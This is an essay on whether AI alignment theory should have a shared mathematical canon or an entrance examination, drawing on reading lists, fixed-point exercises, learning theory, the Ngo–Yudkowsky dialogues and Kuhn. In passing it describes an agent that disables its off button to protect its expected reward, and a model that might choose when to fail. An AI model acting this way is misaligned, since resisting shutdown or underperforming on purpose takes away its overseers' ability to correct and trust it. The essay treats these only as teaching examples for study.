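| Information theory | Measuring what one variable reveals about another | absent | absent | core |
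| Convex optimisation | Finding best solutions under constraints | absent | absent | core |
| Differential equations and dynamical systems | Modelling change over time | absent | absent | core |
| Statistical mechanics | Deriving large-scale behaviour from many small parts | absent | absent | core |
| Economics | Modelling agents that trade | absent | absent | core |
| Topology | Reasoning about continuity and shape | absent | optional | discouraged |
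| Real analysis | Proving facts about limits and integrals | absent | absent | discouraged |
| Abstract algebra | Studying symmetry and other structure | absent | absent | discouraged |

Only three of the 21 subjects are core on all three lists, and six more are core on two. Every core subject on Soares's list is also core on Helm's, so MIRI's two lists look like a shorter and a longer version of one canon. Wentworth's list shares only three core subjects with Soares's, although both wrote for people who want to understand agents mathematically.

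Even the overlap of three depends on the version of the guide. Soares's original had no recommendations on machine learning, and readers soon noticed that it had no AI textbook. He replied that knowing what existing AI could do was useful but not necessary for following MIRI's work. MIRI added the standard AI textbook soon afterwards, and later added books on statistics and machine learning. If we use the original guide, probability is the only subject that is core on every list.

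Lists that name the same subject can also expect different levels of knowledge. Helm wanted people to know probability theory well enough to extend it. Wentworth's minimum is five chapters of E. T. Jaynes's *Probability Theory*, a book that Soares also uses. Soares thought people could do without linear algebra, while Wentworth needed three textbooks and several courses before he felt he had learned it well.

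The one long work that Helm, Wentworth and Soares all recommend is the Sequences, a series of non-mathematical essays. Soares recommends the edited collection, *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*.

### How the MIRI guide aged

The changes to the AI and machine learning sections were among the few that MIRI made to its guide. In a September 2016 note, MIRI said it had begun a second research agenda, on machine learning, which the guide didn't cover. In a March 2019 note, it said it had only lightly updated the guide since 2015. By then MIRI was inviting software engineers to apply for jobs and workshops even if they knew nothing about its research. It referred people who wanted to understand the research to "Embedded Agency", a newer introduction to agent foundations.

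In June 2022 MIRI added that it was hiring less and had paused the workshops. It advised people who wanted to work on alignment to start with other resources, including a post on getting into independent research. That post links to Wentworth's *Study Guide*. A newcomer who followed MIRI's directions could therefore move from a list that starts with set theory to one that doesn't include it.

Mathematics such as Löb's theorem remained valid after 2014, but the research that had made it a prerequisite changed, which makes it hard to settle on a fixed canon. Even at MIRI, not everyone shared the background in the guide. A researcher who joined in 2015 later wrote that they had read basically none of the recommended books. They advised anyone planning to spend two years on the mathematics before asking MIRI for a job to discuss the plan with someone there first.

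### Fixed points as a tested prerequisite

MIRI's 2019 note also recommended the problems in Scott Garrabrant's *Fixed Point Exercises* (2018). There, Garrabrant gave two answers to people who asked him what mathematics they needed for agent foundations. The first was that he had found the introductory class in every subfield helpful and the later classes much less so. The second was to learn enough to understand all fixed point theorems. He considered the answers very similar because these theorems occur throughout mathematics.

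His first answer is hard to reconcile with Wentworth's advice to skip introductory pure mathematics courses and, at a typical university, go straight to the graduate ones. A student who trusted both equally wouldn't know which courses to take.

A fixed point of a function f is an input x for which f(x) = x. Fixed points matter for any agent that predicts itself and acts on the prediction. For example, suppose an AI system announces the probability p that it will accept an offer, and the announcement affects its decision, so it then accepts with probability f(p). The announcement is accurate only if f(p) = p.

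*Topological Fixed Point Exercises*, by Garrabrant and Sam Eisenstat, starts with the one-dimensional Sperner's lemma. Each vertex on a path of n edges is blue or green, with the leftmost vertex blue and the rightmost green. The exercise is to show that an odd number of edges have ends of different colours.

The solution is to walk along the path from left to right. The colour changes exactly when you cross an edge whose ends have different colours. You start on blue, so you are on blue after an even number of changes and on green after an odd number. Since you finish on green, you must have crossed an odd number of these edges. For example, the path blue, green, green, blue, green has three such edges.

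This simple lemma leads to a fixed-point theorem. Let f be a continuous function that takes each number from 0 to 1 to another number in that range. Divide the range into n equal steps, and colour each endpoint x of a step blue if f(x) ≥ x and green if f(x) < x. The point 0 must be blue. If f(1) = 1, then 1 is a fixed point. Otherwise, 1 is green, and by the lemma the number of neighbouring pairs with different colours is odd, so there is at least one such pair, with its points 1/n apart.

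Repeating this with larger and larger n gives a sequence of pairs, and the Bolzano–Weierstrass theorem, which Garrabrant and Eisenstat state in their next exercise, guarantees that some of these pairs close in on a single point p. Each pair has one end where f(x) ≥ x and one where f(x) < x, so by continuity f(p) is both at least p and at most p, which means f(p) = p. The agent in the earlier example can therefore always make an accurate announcement if its behaviour depends continuously on what it announces.

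An examiner could then ask what happens without continuity. Suppose the agent accepts the offer if it announced a probability below one half, and refuses otherwise. Then f(p) is 1 for p below 1/2 and 0 from 1/2 upwards, so no announcement is accurate. The neighbouring points still close in on 1/2, but f(1/2) is 0. Someone who had memorised the proof might not look straight at its last step, as someone who understood it would.

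This exercise also bears on the disagreement about analysis, because it uses continuity and the Bolzano–Weierstrass theorem, which are standard topics in a first analysis course. A student who had skipped that course on Wentworth's advice would have to learn them elsewhere. That wouldn't take long, since the exercise states the theorem, but the student would still need some practice with limits to use it.

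Other exercises need no analysis. In *Fixed Point Discussion*, Garrabrant groups fixed point theorems into topological ones like the theorem above, iterative ones, in which repeating a calculation leads to the fixed point, and diagonal ones. One diagonal argument starts with a set of programs that each answer true or false when given any program in the set. For each program t in the set, g(t) is the opposite of t's answer when run on itself. If some program p in the set computed g, p run on itself would have to give the opposite of its own answer, which is impossible. So no such set contains a program for every true-or-false question about its members. According to nLab's *Lawvere's fixed point theorem*, Cantor's theorem, the halting theorem and Gödel's incompleteness theorem are all instances of one result about fixed points.

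The full *Fixed Points* sequence has about 30 exercises, along with examples of agent foundations research that uses the theorems. Unlike the open research questions in *Alignment research exercises*, most of these exercises have definite answers that a competent mathematician could mark in a few minutes. Garrabrant suggested that local groups work through them together, or that people use them as a goal for learning introductory mathematics from many subfields. One reader asked how long someone with basic algebra and statistics, studying two hours a day, would need before they could understand a technical MIRI paper. Another replied that they had been in that position at the start of the year and could now work through one of the harder papers.

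Agent foundations has had something close to an examination syllabus since 2018, but it has no examiner. People check their own answers or post them for comment.

### The mathematics of newer agendas

Singular learning theory relies on quite different mathematics. In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) use it to explain how training might produce a simple but misaligned model even when the data favour an aligned one. In their hypothetical example, region U of a neural network's parameter space contains a simple, misaligned solution, and region V contains a more complex, aligned solution that fits the data slightly better.

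A Bayesian learner with n data points spreads its belief over both regions. Leaving out smaller terms, the logarithm of the odds in favour of U is

n(L_V − L_U) + (λ_V − λ_U) log n

where L is a solution's average error on the data and λ, its local learning coefficient, measures its complexity. The first term favours the more accurate solution and grows in proportion to n. The second favours the simpler one and grows much more slowly.

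Suppose the misaligned solution has an error of 0.11 and a complexity of 10, while the aligned one has an error of 0.10 and a complexity of 50. With 1,000 data points the expression is −10 + 276, or about 266, so the learner overwhelmingly favours the misaligned solution. With 100,000 it is −1,000 + 461, or about −539, so the learner favours the aligned one. The preference switches at around 43,000 data points. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues note that ordinary neural network training is not Bayesian inference, so the formula is only a guide to what might happen.

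Anyone who knows logarithms and Bayes's rule can follow that calculation. Deriving the formula is much harder, because it requires estimating an integral near a point where the usual approximation by second derivatives fails. Sumio Watanabe, who developed the theory, describes its connections with algebra and statistical mechanics in *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between Statistical Mechanics* (2024). Wentworth's list would prepare a student for the statistical mechanics but not for the algebra, and would leave gaps in the analysis. Soares's guide would teach a student a great deal of logic that the derivation doesn't use.

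Other learning theorists want guarantees about how well a system will do. The usual starting point is probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. Suppose a learner chooses among 1,000 hypotheses, one of which is right, and picks one that fits all its training examples. A hypothesis that is wrong more than 5 per cent of the time has less than a 0.95^m chance of fitting m random examples. The chance that any of the 1,000 is this bad and still fits is therefore less than 1,000 × 0.95^m, which is under 1 per cent for 231 examples. So with at least 99 per cent confidence ("probably"), the learner's hypothesis is right at least 95 per cent of the time ("approximately correct").

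The guarantee applies only to new cases from the same source as the training examples, and it allows some errors. Standard theory treats those errors as random, but the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) points out that an advanced model might choose when to fail. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) extends PAC learning in another direction. Its learner sees a sample of proxies for what people want, each with its own loss measure and acceptable level of loss, and the question is how many proxies the learner must see before it does well on the others.

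Vanessa Kosoy's agenda also belongs to learning theory, but it concerns agents that act. Theorists measure such an agent by its regret, the reward it loses by not knowing the best policy from the start. If the best policy would earn 600 points and the agent earns 530 while learning, its regret is 70. UK AISI's *Learning Theory* builds on Kosoy's work in one of its open questions. The question is whether anyone can design a prior (a starting distribution of belief) that favours simple worlds and for which a computer could find the best plan and calculate the regret in a reasonable time. A theorist working on it would need probability and complexity theory, as well as the careful estimation that analysis courses teach, which is used to prove bounds on regret. This work doesn't require the algebra behind singular learning theory, although AISI covers both on the same page.

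Complexity theory is central to UK AISI's work on debate, in which AI systems argue for and against an answer so that a weaker judge can tell whether it is right. In a recent version, a prover breaks a claim into smaller claims and an estimator assigns probabilities to them. AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory* includes several open problems about this protocol. The existing proof that a suitable estimator exists relies on an algorithm that takes exponential time, and AISI wants a proof that this is unavoidable or a counterexample. Helm's and Wentworth's reading lists would both have prepared a student for this question, while Soares counted complexity among the optional tools.

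UK AISI has run a grant programme, the Alignment Project, whose agenda covers eleven research areas, including cryptography, game theory and cognitive science. The institute doesn't treat these subjects as a common background. *Our priority research areas* divides its questions by discipline and advises readers to skip to their own instead of reading from start to finish. The programme's call for applications welcomed people who were just beginning to explore alignment.

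That policy attracted a wide range of people. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the institute chose from more than 800 applications. The funded projects include one by the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris on rules and incentives for AI systems, and one by Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford on making the results of training more predictable. The two teams would probably not agree on any one mathematics exam as a fair test of competence.

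### How much the agendas share

The lists overlap even less with a mathematics department's canon than with one another. Harvard's qualifying examination covers algebra, real analysis, complex analysis, algebraic geometry, algebraic topology and differential geometry. None of the three lists makes any of the last five core, and the algebra they include is mainly linear. Helm's course in probability theory probably presupposes some real analysis, though he doesn't list it. A student could pass at Harvard without studying logic, complexity theory or probability. She would be well prepared for the algebra in singular learning theory, but would have to start almost from the beginning on programs that reason about proofs.

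An exam limited to what Helm, Soares and Wentworth all consider core would have to draw its questions from probability, machine learning and introductory AI. Many computer science graduates could already pass it. It would still be of some use to a mentor, because the newer agendas all use probability, and adding linear algebra and complexity theory would be fairly easy to justify. But it wouldn't cover the specialised techniques that researchers in any of these agendas use every day.

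The agendas may differ less than their reading lists suggest. Wentworth observed that alignment researchers give "wildly different recommendations" on how to enter the field, that these usually correlate with the paths they took themselves, and that his own guide largely reflects his. When a commenter suggested adding a textbook on algorithmic information theory, he replied that he had read it early on and completely forgotten about it. Some of the differences between the lists therefore probably reflect what each writer happened to study and remember.

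Those accidents can't explain everything, since anyone deriving the formula for the two regions needs some analysis, and anyone settling how the two proof-searching programs behave needs some logic, whatever degree they chose. But the agendas sometimes address the same problem. AISI wants to know whether people can find the situations in which a model would behave badly before it encounters them in use. It suggests one approach that represents the model as a small circuit that calls functions nobody fully understands, and another that uses singular learning theory to find what change in the training data would bring out the behaviour. A complexity theorist and a singular learning theorist could both work on that problem for a year and still be unable to check each other's proofs.

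## The view that missing common background hampers supervision and discussion

Specialists in every large field have trouble checking one another's proofs. They usually cope because each specialism has enough people to check its own work and outsiders can at least follow the introductions to its papers. Advocates of a common background for alignment theory argue that its theorists can't count on either. On this view, mentors and authors lose time finding out what other people know, and critics can't be sure whether they have found a mistake or just lack some background knowledge.

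Alignment researchers have reported all of these difficulties. Most of the reports are one person's impressions, however, and few of them mention examinations.

### The cost to mentors and students

A mentor has to find out what a student already knows before she can teach them. John Wentworth, whose *Study Guide* recommends learning a little about many subjects, mentored in the MATS programme in the summer of 2022. He grouped his participants into teams of three, each with a theorist, an experimentalist and someone to help the other two explain their ideas. In *MATS Models* he writes that experimentalists are the easiest to recruit, because a CV with plenty of machine learning is usually a decent guide and ordinary degrees teach most of the skills. He finds theoretical skill the hardest to recognise, especially because aspiring theorists tend to be bad at explaining things.

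If applicants held a certificate in mathematics, Wentworth would not have to wonder whether they knew linear algebra. But he also wants people who can turn a vague idea into a theorem, and he trains that skill by having them work in pairs. One person might start with the idea that getting ten friends into a room on a particular night requires sending them all the same time and place. The partner keeps asking for concrete examples and repeating the idea back until they have a mathematical claim about how consistent a system's actions must be to bring about an unlikely outcome. Wentworth reports that practically everyone asks for too few examples. Two people with identical degrees would still have to go through this process, because the idea is new to one of them.

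A more obvious problem is the time spent on remedial study, like the three months that Dovetail's fellows needed. This study takes more of the mentor's time when the fellows have different gaps. If four fellows all lack the same three topics that a project needs, the mentor can teach each topic once to the whole group. But if each lacks three topics that the others know, she has to give twelve lessons, each of which only one fellow needs.

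An entrance examination would probably make applicants study before they arrived, which would free the mentor's time. Applicants would still have to spend time studying, and many of them would not be admitted.

### Writing for readers who know different things

An author who can't tell what readers know must either explain the basics again or write for insiders. Yudkowsky has sometimes written for insiders. *A case for AI alignment being difficult* explains the basics again. It restates a view its author learned mainly from Yudkowsky, and is meant to be close enough to his version "that it's possible to talk in the same language". Such restatements are useful, but each takes a capable researcher's time, and readers then have to work out whether it makes the same claims as the original.

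Insiders' writing is hard for newcomers to use. In *Disagreements about Alignment*, a writer who was still forming views on AI safety complains that people who want the best arguments for and against an approach have to search through LessWrong comment threads. The writer suspects some will give up and read machine learning journals instead, where they will find much less debate about whether an approach could work at all.

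A calculation shows why shared background might matter. Suppose a paper needs six background topics, and 80 per cent of its intended readers know each one. If knowing one topic doesn't change a reader's chance of knowing another, only about 26 per cent (0.8⁶) know all six and can follow the paper. If instead the same 80 per cent know all six topics and the rest know none, 80 per cent can follow it. The average reader knows 4.8 topics in both cases, so the whole gain comes from readers knowing the same topics.

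The difference is larger for a conversation about the paper, which needs two people who can follow it. The chance that two randomly chosen readers can both follow it is 7 per cent in the first group and 64 per cent in the second. If the author explained two of the six background topics, the share of the first group who could follow the paper would rise only from 26 to 41 per cent.

Specialisation could make things worse. If four fifths of readers each lacked one topic and the other fifth each lacked two, every topic could still be known to 80 per cent of them, yet nobody could follow the whole paper. Someone who has spent two years on logic has had less time for geometry, so the different reading lists of the research agendas may contribute to this pattern. But people tend to learn related topics together, and anyone who has studied computability has probably met some logic. Nobody has measured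 where alignment theorists fall between these extremes.

The calculation also ignores that readers can look things up, use a theorem without being able to check its proof, and ask each other. Even if knowledge of the topics is independent, the members of a four-person reading group have a 99 per cent chance of knowing all six between them. They still need to find out who knows which topic, and to trust that person's explanation.

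The calculation also assumes that acquiring the common knowledge takes no time from other work and that this knowledge consists of the six topics the paper requires. Both assumptions are probably wrong. Readers who spend a year preparing for an examination lose a year of other work, and an examination limited to what Helm, Soares and Wentworth all consider core would be little help to a reader stuck on Löb's theorem.

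### Results that do not accumulate

If researchers in a field can use one another's results, someone should be able to summarize what they have established so far. In *Some Summaries of Agent Foundations Work*, mattmacdermott (2023) explains that he originally planned a full literature review of agent foundations that would sort the work into helpful categories and list the open problems. He found this "pretty hard to do", left the draft alone for a while, and eventually posted the summaries as they were, hoping that somebody else would write the overview.

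Students may have to assemble the common background themselves. The Moonshot Alignment Program's *Theoretical Agent Foundations* describes agent foundations as "highly fragmented across different researchers" and tells participants that part of their challenge is to bring the scattered work together. A first-year mathematics student doesn't have to do this for algebra, because textbook authors did it long ago.

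It is harder to say that missing background causes the fragmentation, because researchers who all knew the same mathematics could still choose unrelated problems and define their terms differently. To set a syllabus, an examiner in agent foundations would need something like the overview that mattmacdermott couldn't finish. So the field may have to organise its results before it can examine anybody on them.

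Weak reviewing could also explain why results don't build on one another. *An Alignment Journal*, by the founders of a planned academic journal, describes feedback on informally published alignment research as very uneven, with only the most popular work getting deep expert review. A theorist who finds a useful lemma in a forum post therefore often has to check it herself before relying on it, even if she has all the background. An earlier announcement, also titled *An Alignment Journal*, proposes paying reviewers and having them write abstracts that put each paper in context. Such abstracts would help readers whose background differs from the author's, without requiring them to take an examination first.

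### Disagreement or a missing lesson

People sometimes ask agent foundations researchers what experiments they plan to do, implying that a field without experiments has probably lost touch with reality. *Agent foundations*, written by a researcher in the field, describes these conversations as "awkward and unsatisfying for both parties" and attributes this to something the two sides don't share. The researcher may think the critic hasn't understood what the theory is for, when the critic may understand it and think the theory is a mistake. Neither can easily find out whether the critic has understood, since a critic who had missed the point would also feel sure of having understood it.

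The same problem affects organised criticism. *Disagreements about Alignment* proposes that researchers run red-teaming projects to make the strongest possible case that an approach will fail. But the author wonders how many people fully understand the research agenda of Paul Christiano, one of the field's leading researchers. The few who do may well be those who found it promising enough to study for months, so they are not the obvious choice to argue against it.

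### The dialogues between Ngo and Yudkowsky

In September 2021 Richard Ngo and Eliezer Yudkowsky held a series of long text conversations about how hard alignment is, with Nate Soares moderating. Ngo had written that year's introductory course and Yudkowsky had written the Sequences, so both were about as familiar with the field's common reading as anyone. MIRI published the transcripts almost unedited.

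Ngo, the more hopeful of the two, thought AI systems might become good enough to help with alignment research before they became able to take over the world. Yudkowsky thought this unlikely because he believed any system able to do the necessary work would have to use some form of what he called consequentialism. By this he meant searching for actions whose outcomes score highly by some standard, not the moral theory.

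When Ngo asked him to explain these intuitions, Yudkowsky said that people might need practice to see how one structure appears in many places, and that he had "not figured out the homework exercises". A few days later he compared the difficulty to Richard Feynman's story about students who had learned that light reflected from "a medium with an index" is polarised, but hadn't realised that this applied to sunlight on water. Yudkowsky said that he had needed practice himself. He had thought about human intelligence and evolution, but optimisation only became clear to him as a general idea when he wrote a story about a time machine, in which events had to form a consistent loop.

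One exercise he had in mind was to design an agent that lets people switch it off. The usual setting is expected utility theory, in which an agent multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability and picks the action with the highest total. Suppose an agent gets 10 points for finishing a task and none if someone shuts it down, and the chance of a shutdown is 30 per cent. If it leaves the off button alone, it can expect 7 points. If it can disable the button by giving up 1 point, it gets 9, so it does.

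A student might try to fix this by giving the agent 10 points for being switched off as well. But if the agent has only a 90 per cent chance of finishing the task, working on it is worth 9 points on average and being switched off is worth 10, so the agent has a reason to make someone press the button. Yudkowsky hoped that people who had watched enough of their own designs fail would see a general pattern.

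Yudkowsky also saw the weakness in this plan, which is that students can only do the exercise within expected utility theory, and they then tend to say they will build an agent that doesn't use explicit utilities. He thought these students had mistaken a description of what makes any agent effective for an optional component. Much of his disagreement with Ngo was about whether they had.

In a later session, Ngo and Yudkowsky reached the same point, starting from a different question. Ngo asked what a human's utility function is defined over. Yudkowsky suggested taking agents whose choices seemed to break the theory and working out how to pump money from them, "a few dozen times". Ngo then asked about an agent that turns down money because of a concept such as honour.

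Working through enough cases teaches a student to look at the whole pattern of an agent's choices and stop worrying about whether the agent represents its values as numbers. For example, an agent that refuses £100 to break a promise may simply value the promise at more than £100, and nobody can exploit it for that. But if it would accept £40 to drop the promise when the offer is worded differently, and would then pay £60 to reinstate it, anyone who repeats the two deals gains £20 each time.

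Ngo then said that if expected utility theory was as deep as Yudkowsky claimed, it should have made some successful predictions that people hadn't already thought of, as probability theory had through the central limit theorem. Yudkowsky answered that most of the theory's predictions were so obvious that people forgot they were predictions. For example, someone who wants money will look for a way around a regulation that stops them from making it. Ngo replied that any theory can fit what people already know, and that scientists insist on advance predictions because people easily overrate an elegant theory.

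Yudkowsky said he had covered this in the Sequences. Ngo said he knew those writings, which was why Yudkowsky's attitude surprised him. Ngo had read the canon on this point and drawn a different conclusion.

Not all of the difficulties between Yudkowsky and Ngo were this deep. They misunderstood each other for several minutes when Yudkowsky said that "you" could see honour as a means to an end. Yudkowsky meant an observer, but Ngo thought he meant the agent. They also built some common ground very quickly. Yudkowsky gave an example of a task that he thought nobody could get an AI to do without the world ending, which was to make two strawberries identical down to their cells. Ngo called the example useful, and it let him ask about a definite level of ability.

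By the end of the session, Ngo thought he had a reasonable outline of Yudkowsky's views, but his own hadn't changed much. He expected them to shift somewhat as he thought over Yudkowsky's, but he also expected a strong disagreement to remain and wasn't sure what would resolve it. Onlookers also had trouble. One reader asked for a short summary and said that the several hundred words another commenter wrote in reply helped "a little".

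### What an examination could have settled

An examiner could fairly have asked both men to find the money pump in the promise example, or to explain why the agent that gets 10 points for shutdown wants someone to press the button. People on either side would accept the same answers to these questions. An examination of such questions might have saved time, because Yudkowsky could have stopped wondering whether Ngo had done the exercises.

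An exam on expected utility would not have settled the main dispute between Yudkowsky and Ngo. The money pump argument shows that an agent with a certain pattern of choices loses money. Yudkowsky's conclusion also depends on the claim that training a neural network on difficult tasks will produce an agent that avoids such patterns and pursues its goals across many situations. Ngo could have had full marks on the money pump and still doubted this claim about training. *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, which he wrote later that month, starts from the observation that AI systems have solved grand challenges such as chess with far less generality than people expected. Skill with expected utilities doesn't help much in judging how far that observation extends.

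An examiner could also have included the second claim in the exam. Ngo asked why a planning system couldn't be non-consequentialist about the plans it outputs, and Yudkowsky compared this to asking for water that isn't wet. An examiner who marked Ngo's question as an error would have certified that successful candidates accepted Yudkowsky's premises, and would have penalized a reasonable line of thought. When Ngo refined the question by describing a planner that only solves hypothetical problems, Yudkowsky agreed that the idea was coherent and that such a system might be somewhat less dangerous, though it would become very dangerous if someone gave it real problems.

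Yudkowsky might object that neither kind of examination tests what he cares about. Feynman's students could have passed a test on the definition of polarisation, but they didn't realise that it applied to light reflected from the sea. Examiners can use unfamiliar cases to test whether students can apply what they know, but only if the examiners agree on the answers, and Ngo and Yudkowsky disagreed about the unfamiliar case that mattered most to them, advanced AI.

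### Missing background or a hard question

A simpler explanation for disputes like this one is that the questions are hard and there is little evidence. *Disagreements about Alignment* compares alignment with physics, where classical mechanics gave the wrong predictions about black-body radiation and the photoelectric effect, and physicists eventually adopted quantum mechanics. Alignment researchers can't run the equivalent experiment because they don't have the advanced systems they disagree about. They also disagree about whether success with today's weaker systems would be strong evidence or show almost nothing. During the conversations, Soares similarly suggested that Ngo and Yudkowsky might differ over what conclusions one may draw from a given observation.

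If missing background causes the disagreement, people should agree more as they study, even without new evidence. If a lack of evidence causes it, they should agree more as experimental results arrive, including those who never did the exercises.

Another way to separate them is the ideological Turing test, in which someone argues an opponent's position so well that the opponent's allies can't tell the difference. Two people who both pass and still disagree probably aren't missing each other's background. *A case for AI alignment being difficult* predicts that its author would do well at impersonating Yudkowsky on how hard alignment is, though not on when advanced AI will arrive. The author agrees with much of what Yudkowsky thinks, so a pass by one of Yudkowsky's critics would be more informative.

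Ngo and Yudkowsky came close to trying this. Ngo wrote summaries of Yudkowsky's position, and Yudkowsky accepted at least one disputed sentence once Ngo had added "on our current trajectory". But when Yudkowsky asked him to predict his answer to the question about planning systems, Ngo anticipated one objection and missed the one Yudkowsky cared about more, which is some evidence that Ngo still didn't fully understand his position. Yudkowsky had also said early on that he wasn't sure he could summarise Ngo's position without distorting it. When Soares later proposed that each paraphrase the other until the other was satisfied, Yudkowsky expected to find it unusually difficult, and they moved on. If some understanding was missing, both probably lacked it, and an examination based on Yudkowsky's exercises would have tested only Ngo.

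A small trial would give better evidence than any single conversation. Researchers who doubted Yudkowsky's claim could be split at random into two groups. One would work through a few dozen money pumps and shutdown problems, and the other would study cases in which an elegant theory had misled people about AI. Before and after the course, both groups would take a technical test with agreed answers and estimate how likely advanced AI was to pursue goals of its own.

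If the first group's scores rose but its opinions didn't change, missing technique would be a poor explanation for the disagreement. If its opinions moved towards Yudkowsky's but its scores hardly changed, its members might only have picked up their teacher's attitudes. Yudkowsky suspected that something like this had happened to readers of the Sequences, who he thought had absorbed a general style of argument but missed the underlying principles. The trial would favour his explanation only if the first group's scores rose and its opinions changed, with no similar shift in the second group. Nobody could have run the trial in 2021, because Yudkowsky hadn't yet worked out which exercises to set.

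## The view that alignment theory should not fix a canon or an examination

Yudkowsky had trouble writing exercises for his main claim, and an examiner would probably have the same trouble with much of alignment theory. Harvard can set questions on complex analysis because mathematicians agree on the answers, but where alignment theorists still disagree, an examiner would be marking candidates' opinions.

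A set course of study could also keep out people with unusual ideas, and it could take years that the field may not have. It may be unnecessary too, since mentors already judge applicants by their work.

### Textbooks follow results

People often call alignment research pre-paradigmatic, a term from Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). A paradigm, in his sense, is an achievement that a scientific community accepts as the basis for further work. It has to be impressive enough to win people over from rival approaches, and it has to leave them plenty of problems to solve. According to *Pre-paradigmatic*, a page by the group behind the Dovetail fellowship, agent foundations has no generally agreed concepts, theories or methods. Its researchers do broadly agree on which phenomena and problems they want a paradigm for.

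Kuhn used the history of electricity to show what research is like at this stage. In the early 18th century there were almost as many views of electricity as there were important experimenters. Some thought attraction was fundamental and explained repulsion as a mechanical rebound. Others thought the two were equally basic, and a third group, who started from conduction, described electricity as a fluid. Most of these experimenters read one another's work, but their theories resembled each other only loosely. A shared reading list might likewise fail to give alignment theorists a common theory.

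Early electricians also disagreed about which facts mattered. If you rub a glass rod and hold it near chaff, the chaff flies to the rod and then bounces off. Almost none of the early accounts mention the bounce, because it seemed to have nothing to do with electricity. An examiner in 1730 would probably have left it off the syllabus, although later electricians recognised repulsion as an electrical effect.

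The schools came together after Benjamin Franklin explained the Leyden jar, a device for storing electric charge. His theory couldn't account for the repulsion between two negatively charged bodies, but it did better than its rivals. Electricians could then stop going over the fundamentals and start on more precise and demanding work.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* explains how one success can have this effect. The winning school solves problems that rival schools also care about, so members of those schools can see that it has succeeded. When they accept the solution, they also accept the theory and methods behind it and gain a standard for judging later solutions, the kind of standard an examiner needs to mark anything.

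Textbooks come later still. Kuhn wrote that students of the natural sciences relied mainly on textbooks until they began their own research, in the third or fourth year of graduate school. He thought this education was narrower and more rigid than any other, except perhaps in orthodox theology, but extremely effective at preparing students to solve the kinds of problems found in the textbooks. Students of philosophy or the social sciences read more original works and must choose for themselves between competing solutions. An alignment course that assigns Yudkowsky one week and his critics the next is much more like an education in philosophy or the social sciences.

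Kuhn also observed that when a science founded journals and claimed a special place in the curriculum, it had usually just acquired its first paradigm. He thought this pattern had become less reliable by his own time, because these institutions had gained a prestige of their own. Alignment researchers could therefore set up a journal, a graduate course and an examination without having the agreed results that such institutions used to indicate.

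Suppose an examiner in agent foundations asked whether a thermostat is an agent. One candidate might say yes, because it acts to keep the temperature near a target, while another might say no, because it has no model of what its actions will do. Each answer follows from a reasonable definition of "agent", and many of the problems Dovetail works on consist of finding the right definitions. If the examiner marked one answer wrong, passing would mainly show which school the candidate had studied with.

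### What an examiner could already ask

The best reply is that alignment theorists also use a lot of undisputed mathematics. An examiner could test probability, computability and proof writing without asking candidates to define an agent.

One question of that kind is to show that no checker can tell correctly, for every program it reads, whether that program will ever switch off the monitor watching it.

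For any program P that has no access to the monitor, we can write a new program that runs P and then, if P finishes, switches off the monitor. If the checker worked on every program, we could use it on the new program to find out whether P ever finishes. Alan Turing proved that no program can work this out for every P, so the checker can't exist. A good candidate would add that the proof rules out only a checker that works on every program. People can still verify particular programs, or write them in a restricted form that is easier to check. Theorists would have to accept this proof whether they think alignment is nearly hopeless or easy.

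Kuhn's account allows this reply. He wrote that mathematics has had firm paradigms since prehistory, and he made a separate exception for fields such as biochemistry, which grew out of already mature specialties. Alignment theory draws on several mature subjects, so it may not have to start from nothing as the electricians did.

In a 1969 postscript, Kuhn gave the example of chemists in the first half of the 19th century, who shared their tools but not their theory. They agreed that elements combine in constant proportions by weight, but some of them argued fiercely about whether atoms existed. Hydrogen and oxygen, for instance, form water in a ratio of about one to eight. An examiner in 1840 could have asked how much oxygen combines with three grams of hydrogen, and both believers in atoms and sceptics would have answered 24 grams.

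Kuhn changed his mind on another point in the postscript. He now thought that the competing schools in a young science have paradigms too, but that only a mature science has the kind that supplies puzzles a clever person can count on solving. He also noted that a scientific community might have fewer than 25 members. The researchers on a single agenda could therefore have their own model problems and examine their own entrants, perhaps with something like Garrabrant's fixed point exercises. The examiners would have to keep revising the syllabus, since MIRI's research guide fell behind MIRI's own research within a few years.

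However, an examination in settled mathematics would leave out much of what makes alignment theory difficult. Kuhn pointed out that an outsider who hears scientists use the formula f = ma learns little about what they mean by it. Physicists learn to pick out the forces and masses in a new situation by solving problems like the inclined plane and the conical pendulum, many of which they meet in examinations. Alignment theorists have few such problems that every school would accept. A candidate could prove that the checker is impossible and still not know how to turn a worry about deception into a definition.

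Most applicants with a mathematics degree have a transcript that covers the settled material. The examination would be most useful to people who taught themselves, or who came from philosophy and have no record of the probability they know. These are some of the people who critics say are excluded by a set path.

### Refine and the search for unusual theorists

Adam Shimi thought alignment needed many more approaches, and in 2022 he ran Refine, a three-month incubator at the London AI safety lab Conjecture, to help people develop them. In *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* (2022), the lab's description of the programme, he argued that none of the existing approaches looked like a full solution. He also thought that important discoveries in difficult fields usually come from combining evidence gathered from many different angles.

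Shimi blamed the shortage of approaches partly on mentors. A newcomer who learns the subject from an established researcher also picks up that researcher's view of what the problem is, and then finds it hard to see the problem any other way. He had the same complaint about Ngo's introductory course. Refine's participants would instead work with a generalist, in practice Shimi himself, who was supposed to find the strengths and weaknesses of almost any approach.

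He also listed supposed requirements that he thought were mistaken. Newcomers believed they had to read all the earlier work on alignment, but he thought a few key ideas mattered more because the field had more breadth than depth. They also believed they had to master mathematics and philosophy, but in his view a lot of good conceptual work used only the basics of either. He thought they didn't need a background in machine learning either, because they could learn the relevant parts as they went along. Anyone who agreed with him would see little point in an examination on these subjects.

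When choosing participants, Shimi gave priority to people who kept looking for new ways around an obstacle, then to people with strange ideas, and only then to people who understood alignment. Of the five he chose, two already knew the field well, two had thought about it a lot on their own, and one was fairly new to it. Four were from continental Europe and one was from Southeast Asia.

Even Refine had a small canon. Before the programme started, a reading group covered five alignment posts by Andrew Critch, John Wentworth, Evan Hubinger, Paul Christiano and Nate Soares. Participants then spent two weeks on the history and philosophy of science and on how alignment researchers can know anything about systems that don't exist yet. For the remaining ten weeks they proposed ideas, discussed them with Shimi and wrote them up.

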